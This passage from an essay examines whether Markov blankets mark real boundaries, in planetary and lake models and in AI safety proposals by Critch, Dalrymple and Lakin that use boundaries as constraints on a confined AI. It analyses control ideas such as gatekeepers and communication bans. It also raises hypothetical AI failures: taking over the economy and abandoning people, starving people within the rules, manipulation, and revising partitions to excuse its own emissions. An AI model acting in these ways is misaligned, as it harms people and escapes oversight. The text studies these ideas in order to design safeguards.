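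Facchin, in *There is no "inference within a model"*, is more pessimistic than Bruineberg and colleagues. He sees no workable instrumentalist version of the "inference within a model" programme, and argues that neither kind of blanket can settle whether the mind extends beyond the body. Bruineberg and colleagues suggest that researchers could keep active inference as a method for modelling behaviour and drop Friston's blankets, since much of the work in neuroscience and robotics doesn't use them. Dropping the blankets wouldn't help the planetary argument, which uses the blanket to define the agent.

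### Stability when variables are added

A realist about a planetary or ecological blanket would need evidence that it reflects more than the choices of one team. One test is to add variables and see whether the blanket survives. Measuring something new doesn't change the relationships among variables ecologists have already measured, so an exact blanket between two of them will still hold. But the new variable has to be assigned to one side or to the blanket. If it depends on both sides even when the blanket is known, it has to join the blanket, and knowing it may then link the two sides, just as knowing about the fish linked zooplankton and fishing. The test is harder to pass in a simulation, because adding a process changes the equations.

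The 2026 partition passes an easy version of this test. When Rubin and colleagues added a second kind of biomass or a second latitude, the new variables could take the same roles as the old ones. The partition fails once the model includes humanity as a single variable or plants' direct response to light. The 2020 partition can accommodate methane but not direct photosynthesis.

Montgomery and Hipólito's partition cannot fail, since it counts every incoming influence as sensory, so surviving the test is no evidence for it.

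### Agreement between independent modellers

If a boundary is real, separate teams with the same question and the same data should find roughly the same one. The planetary partitions do poorly on this test, even though they are not independent. The 2020 and 2026 teams overlap and ask the same question, yet they give albedo different roles. Montgomery and Hipólito set out to extend the 2020 scheme but drew a much wider boundary. All three partitions put life inside the boundary, but their shared starting point, the Gaia hypothesis, already determined this.

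A fairer trial would give several teams the same output from a detailed Earth system model, with the names of the variables removed. If the teams still separated the living variables from sunlight, this would be strong evidence of a boundary in the modelled system. The trial could also include Beck and Ramstead's algorithm, though it found two reasonable ways to divide Newton's cradle, which suggests that even a good method may not give a single answer. Agreement between the teams would be weaker evidence if they all used similar software.

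### Success in predicting interventions

The most demanding test is to change the outside while holding the blanket fixed. If the blanket is real, the inside should not respond. Observing that the inside and outside are independent given the blanket doesn't guarantee this, because direct influences can cancel out until somebody disturbs one of them. *Redressing the emperor in causal clothing* (Btesh, Bramley and Lagnado, 2022) makes the related criticism that the flexible use of Friston's blankets obscures the difference between predicting from observations and predicting the result of an action.

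Researchers can run this test on a small scale in a plant growth chamber. If they keep the temperature and carbon dioxide constant and dim the lamps enough, the seedlings grow less. The 2026 partition is therefore wrong for a tray of seedlings over a few weeks, though it might still be approximately right for the planet's total biomass over thousands of years. The result is even stronger evidence against the 2020 partition, whose internal states are metabolic rates, including photosynthesis.

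In the 2026 simulation, biomass would pass the test automatically, because its equation leaves out radiation. The published perturbations don't test the blanket either, because Rubin and colleagues suddenly changed the temperature, which is part of the blanket, instead of holding it fixed and changing the sunlight. Montgomery and Hipólito's partition can't be tested until someone specifies which measurable quantities to hold fixed.

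A lake would be easier to test than a planet. Ecologists could fill large tanks beside it with lake water and organisms, and control the light, temperature and inflow. They could then fertilise the surrounding fields without changing the inflow to the tanks. If the algae in the tanks increased anyway, something such as windblown dust or insects must have bypassed the proposed blanket.

The experiment would also need a control, because Pearson's empty discs had a thinner screening band than the self-replicating spots. Ecologists could fill other tanks with lake water without the organisms and test whether the same boundary shields the water's chemistry equally well. If it does, the boundary is real but results from how water and nutrients move rather than from the living community.

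## How AI safety proposals turn blankets into constraints

Some AI safety researchers want to use Markov blankets to limit what AI systems may do. Teaching an AI system everything that people value is hard, because people disagree and nobody has written it all down. It would be simpler to require the system not to violate the boundaries of people, and perhaps those of other living things. Chris Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024) gives the example of a bacterium. Respecting its boundary means not disrupting its membrane, which doesn't require knowing what the bacterium prefers.

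The dispute over whether Markov blankets are real has practical consequences for AI safety proposals. Scientists can redraw an unhelpful boundary, but the boundary in a safety rule must already be in the right place when a capable system starts making plans.

### Critch's definition

The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave a detailed definition of such boundaries in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). A living system, on this definition, meets four conditions:

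1. It is part of the world.
2. It has a boundary that approximately separates its interior from the rest of the world, in terms of cause and effect.
3. The boundary has active features, which carry influence outward, and passive features, which carry influence inward.
4. The boundary and the interior together make decisions that keep all four conditions true.

Critch calls the interior the viscera (V), divides the boundary into two parts, A and P, and calls everything else the environment (E). V, A, P and E correspond to Friston's internal, active, sensory and external states, and Critch's definition rules out the same four direct influences. Together, the four variables describe the world completely. The world changes in steps, and each step depends only on the one before.

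Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures the leaks in each direction:

Infiltration = Agg I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = Agg I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

The prime marks the next time step, and I is conditional mutual information. Infiltration measures how much knowing the environment helps predict the system's next interior and actions, once its present interior, actions and perceptions are known. Exfiltration measures how much knowing the interior helps predict the next perceptions and environment, once the present actions, perceptions and environment are known. "Agg" combines the values from all time steps into one number, such as an average or a maximum. The choice matters because one fatal moment hardly changes an average over 80 years, but it can determine the maximum.

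Suppose a healthy frog sits in water that has a 50% chance of containing a poison it can't sense. If the poison always makes the frog ill by the next step, and nothing else does, infiltration for that step is one bit. If the poison makes the frog ill only half the time, infiltration is 0.31 bits. For exfiltration, Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) gives the example of mind-reading, in which a person's thoughts affect the world without the person expressing them.

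The measures avoid the problem with the pond's bacteria because they cover only the next time step. If the pond changes in discrete steps, the next number of bacteria depends only on the present number and water temperature, so infiltration is zero. In the original continuous version, infiltration depends on how often we sample the pond. With k = 1, it is about 0.00005 nats if we sample every tenth of a unit of time and 0.013 nats if we sample once per unit, because the air then has time to warm the water and the water has time to affect the bacteria. Critch mentions that a later version could include the length of the time step but doesn't consider this crucial. The length would matter for people, because with one-day steps, an ordinary conversation at noon could count as infiltration.

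The measures also depend on which histories of the world are likely. If no poison ever reaches the pond, infiltration is zero even if the frog has no defence against it. Low infiltration in past records therefore doesn't show that a boundary would withstand something new, such as a technique invented by an AI system.

Infiltration is also zero if the frog can taste the poison but can't escape it, because its sensory state already reveals what is in the water. The poison still makes the frog ill, but a purely observational measure can't detect this direct influence. To detect it, an experimenter would have to add the poison without changing the taste.

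### Decisions that keep a system going

Critch's fourth condition uses a decision rule, a function that takes the present V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. The environment is not an input, so the rule describes the system as if its surroundings affected it only through its perceptions. The rule's error is the difference between these probabilities and the real ones. If we measure the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of Critch's suggestions, the smallest average error any rule can achieve in a step equals the infiltration in that step.

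A rule fits a system over a period if its total error stays small. The frog's decisions must therefore not destroy the frog, because a rule for how frogs behave does not describe a dead one. A matching "situation rule" describes the environment and must also stay accurate. Critch suggests that this could define a niche, meaning surroundings hospitable enough for the system to continue.

Critch stresses that the error measures how predictable a system is, not how well it decides. Any function with the right inputs and outputs counts as a rule, so a boulder seems to qualify. Its next state depends on its present state and on what happens at its surface, and this description can stay accurate for thousands of years. The formal definition therefore doesn't distinguish living things from lifeless ones, and someone using it for safety still has to decide which boundaries deserve protection.

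After drafting the definition, Critch found an almost identical diagram in a 2022 textbook on active inference that Friston co-wrote. He welcomed the similarity but rejected the idea that organisms minimise free energy, for three reasons:

- Many organisms settle for what is good enough and don't optimise.
- Organisms can cooperate to save energy and spend it on other goals.
- Organisms probably exist because they tend to keep functioning as decision-makers, not because they minimise surprise.

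The second reason seems to concern physical energy, which Friston's quantity does not measure. The third reason is stronger. Someone who emigrates gives up familiar conditions but keeps making decisions, and Critch's definition covers this person without treating the old conditions as preferences.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher who had developed a related theory of agents, praised the post but doubted that boundaries divide neatly into active and passive parts. The temperature of a person's skin, for instance, depends on both blood flow and the weather. Critch replied that the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing credit, could be used to assign each feature to the side that controls it more. Garrabrant agreed that this would produce a division but was not convinced it would be a natural one.

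### Dalrymple's prohibitions

David Dalrymple, a software engineer known online as davidad, wanted to use boundaries in a proposal for controlling very capable AI. Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) collects his statements on the proposal. People would keep the AI confined and accept from it only plans for limited tasks over limited periods. Each plan would need a proof that it meets certain safety criteria, including respect for human boundaries.

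The plan depends on what Dalrymple calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. "Deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions. According to the hypothesis, people can write an understandable list of features of possible futures such that:

- if every feature stays close to zero, humanity will very probably survive, and
- keeping them all close to zero is feasible with technology within the reach of science.

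Boundary violations are his main candidate for the list. The two parts of the hypothesis are in tension, because a longer list is less likely to leave out something fatal but more likely to forbid things that people do every day.

The hypothesis concerns survival rather than quality of life. An April 2023 explanation of the plan quotes Dalrymple as saying it could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer "takes place inside the Markov Blanket". But tobacco smoke and some viruses enter from outside and cause cancer, so a boundary rule might prevent some cancers even if it ruled out treating them.

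In a 2024 dialogue with Lakin, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple said he wanted to formalise prohibitions on harming people and disrespecting their autonomy. The most ambitious version would also forbid excluding people from cooperation. For example, an AI system might predict people so well that it treats them as part of the environment. Boundaries could identify them as separate players whose choices count in any bargain.

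Lakin also proposed that boundaries matter to some degree for plants and animals, and perhaps for nations, institutions and other things. Dalrymple agreed "to first order", but didn't say how much weight each should have. One commenter pointed out that community and property boundaries vary with law and custom, so someone has to choose them. An AI system can't find such boundaries by measuring information alone.

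### What counts as a violation

In the 2023 post, Lakin defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human Markov blanket. In a January 2024 comment on Lakin's later post, Dalrymple gives a more demanding definition that compares two models of a person and their surroundings. One lets the outside affect the inside only through the boundary, and the other also allows direct influences. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the first model's predictions worse relative to the second's, compared with what would have happened without the action.

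Dalrymple was answering a reader who had asked what "piercing" a boundary means and had listed several specific cases. He applied the definition to them:

| Action | Does it pierce the person's boundary? |
|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not |
| Having a cure and not sharing it with a dying person | Definitely not |
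| Enclosing an occupied house in concrete | Probably |
| Offering a bad trade to someone who has just seen an advertisement | Definitely not |
| Showing the person that advertisement | Maybe |

Speech normally reaches people through their senses, which the first model includes. A sound loud enough to injure them would be different. The concrete probably counts because a model of ordinary human behaviour predicts that people can walk out into nearby streets.

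The answer about food matters most for safety. Presumably, destroying food doesn't count as piercing a boundary because an ordinary model of a person already predicts that someone without food will starve. An AI system could therefore starve everyone to death without piercing a boundary. Dalrymple accepts that prohibitions are not enough and would add a few positive goals, such as providing clean water and food and keeping the air breathable.

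He calls advertising a weak point of the approach. Familiar forms of persuasion don't count as violations, although some already do harm, and a very capable system might persuade people in ways that are hard to distinguish from ordinary conversation. One of his suggestions is to ban superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. Less capable AI systems would check each proposed action and reject any that could carry a meaningful message.

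These proposals run into difficulties even with a single cell. A commenter on Lakin's post noted that many viruses enter a cell because the cell lets them in, as it does nutrients, and saw no way to separate the two without referring to the cell's preferences. Dalrymple's definition might separate them, because a model of a healthy cell predicts the effects of nutrients but not those of an infection. But infections are common, so a model of typical cells would have to predict their effects too.

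### Consent and boundary protocols

An AI system that protected boundaries too zealously would stop a surgeon from cutting out a tumour, even if the patient had agreed to the operation. Dalrymple uses this example to explain "boundary protocols", Critch's idea that there are proper procedures for opening a boundary. In the 2024 dialogue, Dalrymple said that these protocols would be strictly better than his own version if they worked, but that he couldn't see how to supply the mathematics.

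Critch's 2022 post gives a partial answer. Two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes to exchange DNA. Alex's decision rule leads Alex to open up, but Bailey's own rule still determines whether Bailey does the same. Material crosses both boundaries, but Critch doesn't count this as a violation because the exchange follows both rules.

A surgical patient's decision rule could similarly include signing a consent form and lying down on the operating table. However, the operation changes the patient's interior in ways that the patient, under anaesthetic, doesn't perceive. Infiltration would be high with or without consent, so a protocol would need rules for when to override the measure. It would also have to distinguish free consent from consent that an AI system had obtained by manipulation. Forbidding the system to communicate with people would remove that danger, but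 a human doctor would then have to explain the operation to the patient.

### How a system could find the boundaries

Before an AI system can respect a boundary, someone has to locate it in a model of the world. Lakin suggests doing this with causal discovery, a family of methods for working out from data or experiments which variables influence which others.

DeepMind (2022) offered a causal definition that could help, in which agents are systems that adapt their behaviour when the effects of their actions change. Suppose a crow pulls a string to lift a piece of food, and an experimenter then changes the setup so that pulling no longer raises the food. If the crow learns this and stops pulling, it meets the definition. A river does not, because it keeps flowing downhill whatever effect the water has when it arrives.

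The test finds agents, which aren't always the beings that need protection. A patient in a coma doesn't adapt to anything but still has a body that others shouldn't harm. The most informative experiments also change what people's actions achieve, which could itself be an intrusion.

Gunnar Zarncke tried to find agents by observation alone in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (December 2025). The method starts with a record of many unlabelled variables over time:

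1. Discard the variables that hardly change.
2. Group the rest into clusters that share a lot of information.
3. Test whether each cluster has a blanket. Given its present internal, sensory and active states, its next internal state should tell us almost nothing about the next state of its surroundings.
4. If the clusters fail, try again with fewer of them.
5. Label the variables in each successful cluster as internal, sensory or active, and everything else as external.

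The test in the third step tolerates a small leak, ε, because Zarncke accepts that no real boundary is perfect. Zarncke tried the method on a simulation of simple machines in a shared environment. When the machines shared resources or otherwise interacted, the method quickly merged them into one agent. It also merged machines that behaved identically, such as separate solar panels responding to the same sunlight, and often misclassified variables that rarely changed.

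Treating two people who live together as one agent would be a serious fault in a safety system, because harm from one to the other would take place inside the blanket, where a boundary rule doesn't apply. The record may also never show some of the most important things about a person, such as how they respond to a serious injury, because such changes are rare.

Zarncke lists further problems with the method. It needs many samples, and the number of combinations to check grows very quickly with the number of variables. An unmeasured common cause can put a boundary in the wrong place, and nobody can record everything inside a human being. The method doesn't yet work on real-world data, and it would need a way to follow things that move.

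### Leventov's objection

Roman Leventov, in a 2023 comment on the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, argued that no finite list of prohibitions can guarantee humanity's survival and that following one could even lead to a dystopia. Leventov didn't doubt that researchers could define boundaries formally, and considered them important for ethics. The objection was to making them into a simple rule. Lakin replied to each of three examples:

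| Leventov's example | Lakin's reply |
|---|---|
| A surgeon rightly crosses a patient's boundary. | There is no conflict if the patient has consented. |
| AI takes over the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it, then stops maintaining it and lets them die. | If the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. |
| Killing Hitler in 1940 would have been right. | The rule might have to minimise the total number of violations. |

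The first and third examples show that a boundary rule would sometimes forbid the right action. This would be a serious fault in a complete theory of ethics, but Dalrymple's hypothesis is only that the rule would help people survive, and it could do that even if it forbade some useful operations.

The abandoned economy does threaten the hypothesis. Lakin's reply covers only a system that has made a promise, but people could come to depend on AI gradually, without any agreement. Dalrymple's positive goals are a better reply, because a system that must keep people supplied with food and water can't stop. But the list of goals then has to include everything people can't live without, in a future economy nobody has seen. Leventov's point about finite lists applies to positive goals as much as to prohibitions.

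Lakin was uneasy about the reply on Hitler because minimising total violations comes close to utilitarianism, which judges actions by their overall results. The system could then violate one person's boundary to prevent two other violations. Minimising violations also blurs the difference between respecting boundaries and defending them. A system can respect boundaries by doing nothing, but Dalrymple has also spoken of one that would "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". Such a system would have to act, sometimes against people, and would need much more power.

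Another commenter on Lakin's 2024 post suspected that any definition of a boundary would fail in one of two ways. If the boundary is narrow, it is easy to harm someone without crossing it, such as by killing their family. If it is wide enough to include everything a person cares about, people's boundaries overlap and everyone crosses them constantly. Whether an action was acceptable would then depend on who had consented to what, not on whether it crossed a boundary. The commenter didn't prove this, but Dalrymple's answers show the first problem, and he adds positive goals to try to avoid it without widening the boundary.

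According to another comment, an AI system that already wants to hurt someone could find gaps in the definition that no human had thought of, so patching the known gaps would give little protection. Dalrymple's requirement that people confine the system and check its plans is meant to help, but proving that a plan respects a flawed definition doesn't protect against the flaw.

### The state of the work in 2026

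Dalrymple became director of Safeguarded AI, a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that each leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Funding a team to develop specialised AI for the programme no longer seemed worthwhile, because general models would soon have many of the same abilities. ARIA moved £18 million from that work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It later cancelled a planned funding round for physical systems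 controlled by software and made cybersecurity the main application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million, and Nora Ammann is now its director, with Dalrymple as a technical adviser.

The revised plan, which Ammann set out in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), mentions neither Markov blankets nor the boundaries of protected beings. Ammann attributes the change of direction to the speed of AI progress and the declining chance of an international agreement on gatekeepers. The absence of blankets and boundaries from the plan doesn't mean ARIA tested the idea and found that it failed.

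The safety requirements in the new plan are statements in formal logic about what a system may do over time. For example, a requirement might limit the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. Someone could write a boundary rule in this form, but under the plan, the people who write each requirement define harm. The plan also includes research on how to find out what the people affected want and combine their preferences. Critch and Dalrymple had hoped that boundaries would make much of this unnecessary.

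Measuring harm by comparing a system's behavior with doing nothing can miss harm, as Leventov's abandoned economy illustrates. Once people depend on AI for food, a system that stops working is doing nothing, so it causes no harm by this measure. The comparison would detect the harm only if it started before people became dependent.

The closest thing to a boundary in the programme's recent work is a firewall. Critch had listed firewalls among his examples of boundaries, along with cell membranes and national borders. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with a mathematical proof of correctness, which would protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. Engineers design a firewall and can specify exactly which messages may pass, so they don't have to discover where the boundary is.

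Research on the boundaries of living things continues on a smaller scale outside the programme. Zarncke's method dates from December 2025, and online posts from March and June 2026 still cite Critch's definition. Nobody appears to have published a working AI system that detects the boundaries of real living things and refuses to violate them. Ammann's plan lists ecological and biodiversity modelling among its possible applications, but the purpose is to make scientific models easier to check, not to find boundaries that an AI system must respect.

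## What a blanket-based constraint would protect in an ecosystem

Dalrymple agreed in 2024 that boundaries matter to some degree for plants and animals, but his dialogue with Lakin gives no example of what a boundary rule would forbid people from doing to a forest or the biosphere. The planetary model of Rubin and colleagues is simple enough to calculate an example. Nobody appears to have published such a calculation, so the one below is only an illustration. It adds industrial emissions to the model and scores them with infiltration, Critch's measure of outside influence that bypasses a system's perceptions.

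### Industrial emissions as infiltration

In the 2026 partition, biomass is internal, carbon dioxide is active, temperature is sensory and net sunlight is external. Volcanoes are the model's only source of carbon dioxide. If we add industrial emissions and treat industry as part of the biosphere's environment, an external state changes an active state directly, which the partition does not allow.

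For one time step, the calculation goes as follows:

1. An observer uses the present biomass, carbon dioxide and temperature to predict the next level of carbon dioxide.
2. The prediction has two sources of error. One is the model's random noise, with variance σ². The other is the part of the emissions that those three quantities don't predict, with variance rσ².
3. The error therefore has a total variance of σ²(1 + r). If the observer also learns how much industry is emitting, the variance drops to σ².
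4. If the two sources of error are independent and have bell-shaped distributions, the information gained is half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between those variances:

Infiltration = ½ log₂(1 + r) bits per step.

When r is 3, infiltration is 1 bit. It grows slowly after that, and r has to reach 15 before infiltration is 2 bits.

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide emissions for the year. This would add 4.9 parts per million to an atmosphere the size of the model's if all of it stayed in the air, but the land and ocean absorb part of it. The model's random noise changes carbon dioxide by about 0.1 parts per million over a year, so the emissions are almost 50 times as large as the noise.

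Infiltration, however, depends only on the unpredictable part. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a projection ranging from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent, and we can use this uncertainty as a rough stand-in. Half of that range is about 0.05 parts per million. If we treat this as a standard deviation, r is about 0.27 and infiltration is 0.17 bits for the year. The true figure could be higher, because forecasters know the previous year's emissions and the observer in the calculation doesn't. Still, this estimate for a year of the world's fossil-fuel emissions is lower than the one bit of infiltration in a single step for the frog with an even chance of swimming in undetectable poison.

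An unexpected fall in emissions adds to infiltration as much as an unexpected rise. Carbon Brief reports that emissions from oil are likely to drop by 1.9 per cent in 2026 because of the conflict in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. This shock would add to infiltration even though it puts less carbon dioxide into the air. An AI system instructed to minimise infiltration would try to make emissions steadier and would have a reason to oppose a fast but irregular cut.

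Planting trees is also a violation if people are outside the boundary, because it changes biomass, an internal state, without acting through temperature. According to the Global Carbon Project, new and replanted forests in China, the European Union and the United States take up 0.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Infiltration measures how much an outsider affects a system, not whether the system is better or worse off, so it doesn't distinguish tree planting from damage.

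### Moving humanity inside the boundary

Now suppose industry is part of the biosphere. People as a whole don't fit any of the four roles, but emissions alone can be an internal state, provided they don't respond directly to sunlight. The observer then knows the emissions from the start, and the environment consists only of net sunlight. Because net sunlight has no direct effect on biomass, emissions or carbon dioxide, infiltration is zero. The same 38.2 billion tonnes of emissions now count as the biosphere acting on its own atmosphere, as it did when microbes first added large amounts of oxygen to the air.

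Placing industry inside or outside the blanket is defensible. People are animals, and Montgomery and Hipólito place humanity inside Gaia, but it is also natural to think of industry as something that happens to the living world. In a safety rule, the choice determines what people and AI systems may do. A coal company would want industry on the inside, and a company that runs AI systems could argue that its data centres belong there too, as part of the human economy.

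Letting an algorithm draw the boundary could make this worse. Zarncke's method for finding agents accepts a group of variables if little information leaks across its boundary. An outsider that constantly interferes with a system causes a large leak. The easiest way to remove the leak is to count the outsider as part of the system, so a search for such boundaries will tend to include whatever interferes most. It might treat a river and the dam that controls it as one system, and then nothing the dam did to the river would count as a violation.

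A modeller can prevent this by restricting which boundaries the algorithm may consider. Beck and Ramstead note that carefully chosen constraints can control a boundary's shape and how it changes over time. But a modeller who uses such a constraint to place industry outside the biosphere has decided where industry belongs before running the algorithm.

### Steady harm

A perfectly steady emission scores zero wherever we put industry, because r is zero. The amount makes no difference.

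Suppose industry emits exactly 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide every year for a century, and all of it stays in the air. Carbon dioxide in the model would rise from its usual 180 parts per million to about 670, enough to eventually warm the planet by nearly 4 °C, but infiltration from these constant emissions would be zero throughout.

This is a known weakness of the kind of quantity Critch uses. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) argues that conditional mutual information is not a suitable measure of causal strength in general. *Information Flows?* (2015) similarly criticizes transfer entropy, a closely related measure, which can underestimate influence.

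Two other papers change the measure so that a cause can count even if it does not vary in practice. *Potential Conditional Mutual Information* (2017) replaces the observed distribution of the cause with one that the researcher fixes in advance. For example, if we treated every level of emissions from zero to today's as equally likely, emissions would score about 3.6 bits a year, however steady they were in practice. *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity* (2016) proposes using the largest amount of information that the cause could transmit.

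The drawback is that this score measures what industry could do, so it would be the same if every power station shut down but could still restart. Such a score might suit a rule about very capable AI systems, whose abilities are a concern in themselves, but it would not help decide whether a factory is polluting a lake.

A better option uses the decision rules in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. Infiltration is the error of the best possible rule, and the best rule for an industrial planet includes the steady emissions. But regulators could instead fix the rule beforehand, using the model without industry, and keep it. In the model, a shift of 4.9 parts per million against noise of 0.1 gives an error of

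½ × (4.9 / 0.1)² ≈ 1,200 nats,

or about 1,700 bits, every year. Emissions that had an infiltration of zero now have an enormous score. Fixing the rule also stops anyone from moving industry inside the boundary later.

The drawback is that any lasting change would raise the error, whatever its cause, including a long series of volcanic eruptions. Dalrymple's definition helps because it compares what happens with an action to what happens without it. The regulators would also have to choose a date for the original rule. If they describe a wetland as it was in 1950, after farmers had drained half of it, restoring the drained half would count as an intrusion.

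### Blankets inside other blankets

*«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes Critch's suggestion that the principles for respecting boundaries are simple enough to transfer across species and scales. If so, a safety rule could protect cells, organisms and ecosystems, but protecting one level would often conflict with protecting another.

Bark beetles in a spruce forest lay their eggs under the bark, where the larvae feed, and a large outbreak can kill most of the mature trees. To stop it, foresters cut down infested trees and remove them before the next generation of beetles emerges. This violates the boundaries of the beetles and of the felled trees, but if the foresters do nothing, the beetles violate the boundaries of many more trees.

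At the level of the forest, the outbreak isn't a violation, because the beetles already live inside the boundary. For the same reason, Dalrymple expected that a boundary rule would not protect against cancer. A rule that protected only the forest's boundary would stop the foresters, who come from outside, but not the beetles. The outbreak may have an outside cause, such as a run of mild winters that let more beetles survive. But if temperature is one of the forest's sensory states, the rule would permit this influence.

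Controlled fires raise the same problem. In some forests, people burn dead wood and undergrowth in mild weather so that later fires will be less severe. The burning kills insects, small animals and seedlings. A rule against violating boundaries itself would prevent an AI system from lighting such a fire, but a rule to minimise violations overall might require it to light one.

It can also be unclear who has crossed a boundary. The Global Carbon Project expects emissions from land-use change to reach 5.1 billion tonnes in 2026, partly because of peat fires in Southeast Asia. People light almost all of these fires, but they spread because El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, has made the region drier. Serious damage therefore usually requires both the drought and someone to light the fire. *Information Flows?* criticises transfer entropy for assigning this kind of joint influence to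 a single source, and a boundary rule based on infiltration could have the same flaw.

Changes in which species belong to an ecosystem create a further conflict. Suppose ships accidentally bring rats to an island, and the rats eat seabird eggs. Their arrival violates the island's boundary. A century later, a model fitted to recent data would include the rats among the island's species, so killing them to save the last seabirds would violate the boundary too. Under a model from before the rats arrived, killing them would not violate it.

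Leventov, the critic of finite lists of prohibitions, thought that good behaviour would require resolving conflicts among endlessly many ways of dividing up the world. One reader of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* proposed a weighted sum of all possible boundaries, with most of the total weight going to individual humans, but wondered how this would affect dogs. Someone would have to choose the weights before they could settle the beetle case. If a forest has a weight of 1,000 and each beetle a weight of 0.01, then a million beetles outweigh the forest by ten to one.

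Other alignment researchers accept that such comparisons are unavoidable. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to help people flourish, states that AI systems will have to explicitly weigh human prosperity against animal flourishing, and economic growth against ecosystem conservation.

### Consent on behalf of a forest

The exception for a surgeon whose patient has consented doesn't carry over to ecosystems in any simple way, because an ecosystem can't consent to having its undergrowth burned or its rats poisoned.

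A patient's agreement means something because the patient could have refused, and it is hard to think of anything a forest could do that would count as a refusal. Critch's two single-celled organisms exchange DNA by following their own decision rules, without having to say anything. If following a rule counts as agreement, then perhaps a forest agrees to a controlled fire, since some pines release their seeds after one. But grass grows on cleared land just as regularly, so by this standard the forest would also have agreed to the clearing.

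People could appoint someone to decide for the ecosystem instead. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* recommends the Belmont Report, a set of American principles for research on people, as a model of respect for autonomy. The report allows third parties to decide for those who can't decide for themselves. New Zealand applied a similar idea to nature in 2017, when its parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person and provided for two guardians to act on its behalf.

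Guardians would make the rule workable, but they would need some idea of what is good for the ecosystem. An unconscious patient's guardian can usually assume that recovery is good and can ask the family what the patient would have wanted. A forest's guardian has to decide whether the forest is better off with more trees, more species or the species it had a century ago. The guardian would have to supply preferences for the forest, even though relying on boundaries was supposed to make that unnecessary.

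### Possible repairs

The constraint could reduce the conflicts by protecting only systems whose own decisions keep them going, which is Critch's fourth condition. If "decisions" is read strictly as choices among alternatives, people and many animals would qualify, but forests would not. This would remove the conflict between a forest and its beetles, but the forest would have no protection of its own, so the rule would permit any damage to it that spared the animals.

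A looser reading of the condition would allow ecosystems and might also prevent people from excusing emissions by counting industry as part of the biosphere. If industry eventually changes the climate so much that the old decision rule no longer describes the system, then a biosphere that includes industry doesn't keep itself going and isn't a valid choice of system. This argument works over a thousand years, but over ten years the rule might still describe the system well. The condition would also withdraw protection from any system that endangers itself, such as a heavy smoker, and few people would want an AI system to respect a smoker's boundary less because of the smoking.

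Another repair is to test each action against many reasonable partitions. If the rule forbids any action that counts as a violation in at least one of them, nobody can excuse erratic emissions by choosing the one partition that gives zero. However, this version produces many false alarms. If 20 partitions each wrongly flag a harmless action 5 per cent of the time, independently, the rule would forbid 64 per cent of harmless actions. Forbidding only actions that count as violations in every partition would produce few false alarms, but it would allow erratic emissions again. If the score is infiltration, neither version forbids a steady emission, because it scores zero in both of the partitions above.

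The most direct way to cover emissions is to set limits on the condition of the air and water. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Lakin proposed listing clean water and clean air separately, and Dalrymple agreed. A limit on atmospheric carbon dioxide would catch steady emissions because they accumulate. The Global Carbon Project expects the level to be 427.7 parts per million in 2026, 54 per cent above pre-industrial levels. It also estimates that people can emit another 150 billion tonnes before warming reaches 1.5 °C, which is less than four years of emissions at the current rate. A steady emitter uses up this budget as fast as an erratic one that emits the same total.

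Such limits are easy to check, but the boundary then does little to define what is protected, and someone has to identify every substance and condition that matters. Whether water is "clean" also depends on who is using it. The chlorine in tap water makes it safer for people but can kill fish and tadpoles. A positive goal also gives an AI system a reason to intervene. A system told to keep the atmosphere hospitable might dim the sunlight reaching the Earth, which a simple prohibition would never lead it to do.

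The remaining option is to let law and custom choose the boundary openly. A commenter on the 2024 dialogue suggested this, thinking that AI systems would be easier to introduce if they followed boundaries the law already protects. The commenter also asked how much of a toxin one person could give another before it counted as a violation, and whether breathing out carbon dioxide was acceptable. Environmental regulators routinely answer such questions by setting limits, and people who disagree can challenge those limits in court or vote for someone else.

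This is the most honest of the repairs, because it doesn't present a choice as a discovery. But it gives up Critch's hope that very different parties could agree on boundaries because anyone can measure them. Laws also differ between countries that share air, and many ecosystems have little legal protection. A company or an AI system that could influence legislators could still get the law to stop counting something as a harm, although it would have to do so in public.

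### What a usable rule has to specify

Whichever repair people choose, they would have to settle several things before an AI system started to follow the rule:

1. Which variables count. The 2026 model leaves out methane. If someone added it as an external state, even huge and erratic releases would have zero infiltration, because methane acts on life by changing the temperature, and temperature is a permitted channel.
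2. Which side of the boundary people, their machines and the AI system itself are on, and who may change this later. An AI system that could revise the partition could excuse its own emissions.
3. The length of the time step. If the unexpected part of the emissions lasts all year, infiltration is 0.17 bits with yearly steps but only 0.019 bits per step with the model's steps of a tenth of a year. A limit of 0.1 bits per step would forbid the emissions in the first case and allow them in the second. Stating the limit per year removes most of the difference. A single step length would still suit an ecosystem badly, because bacteria can divide within an hour and trees live for centuries. In the 2024 dialogue, Dalrymple called the definition's single global clock "clearly inadequate".
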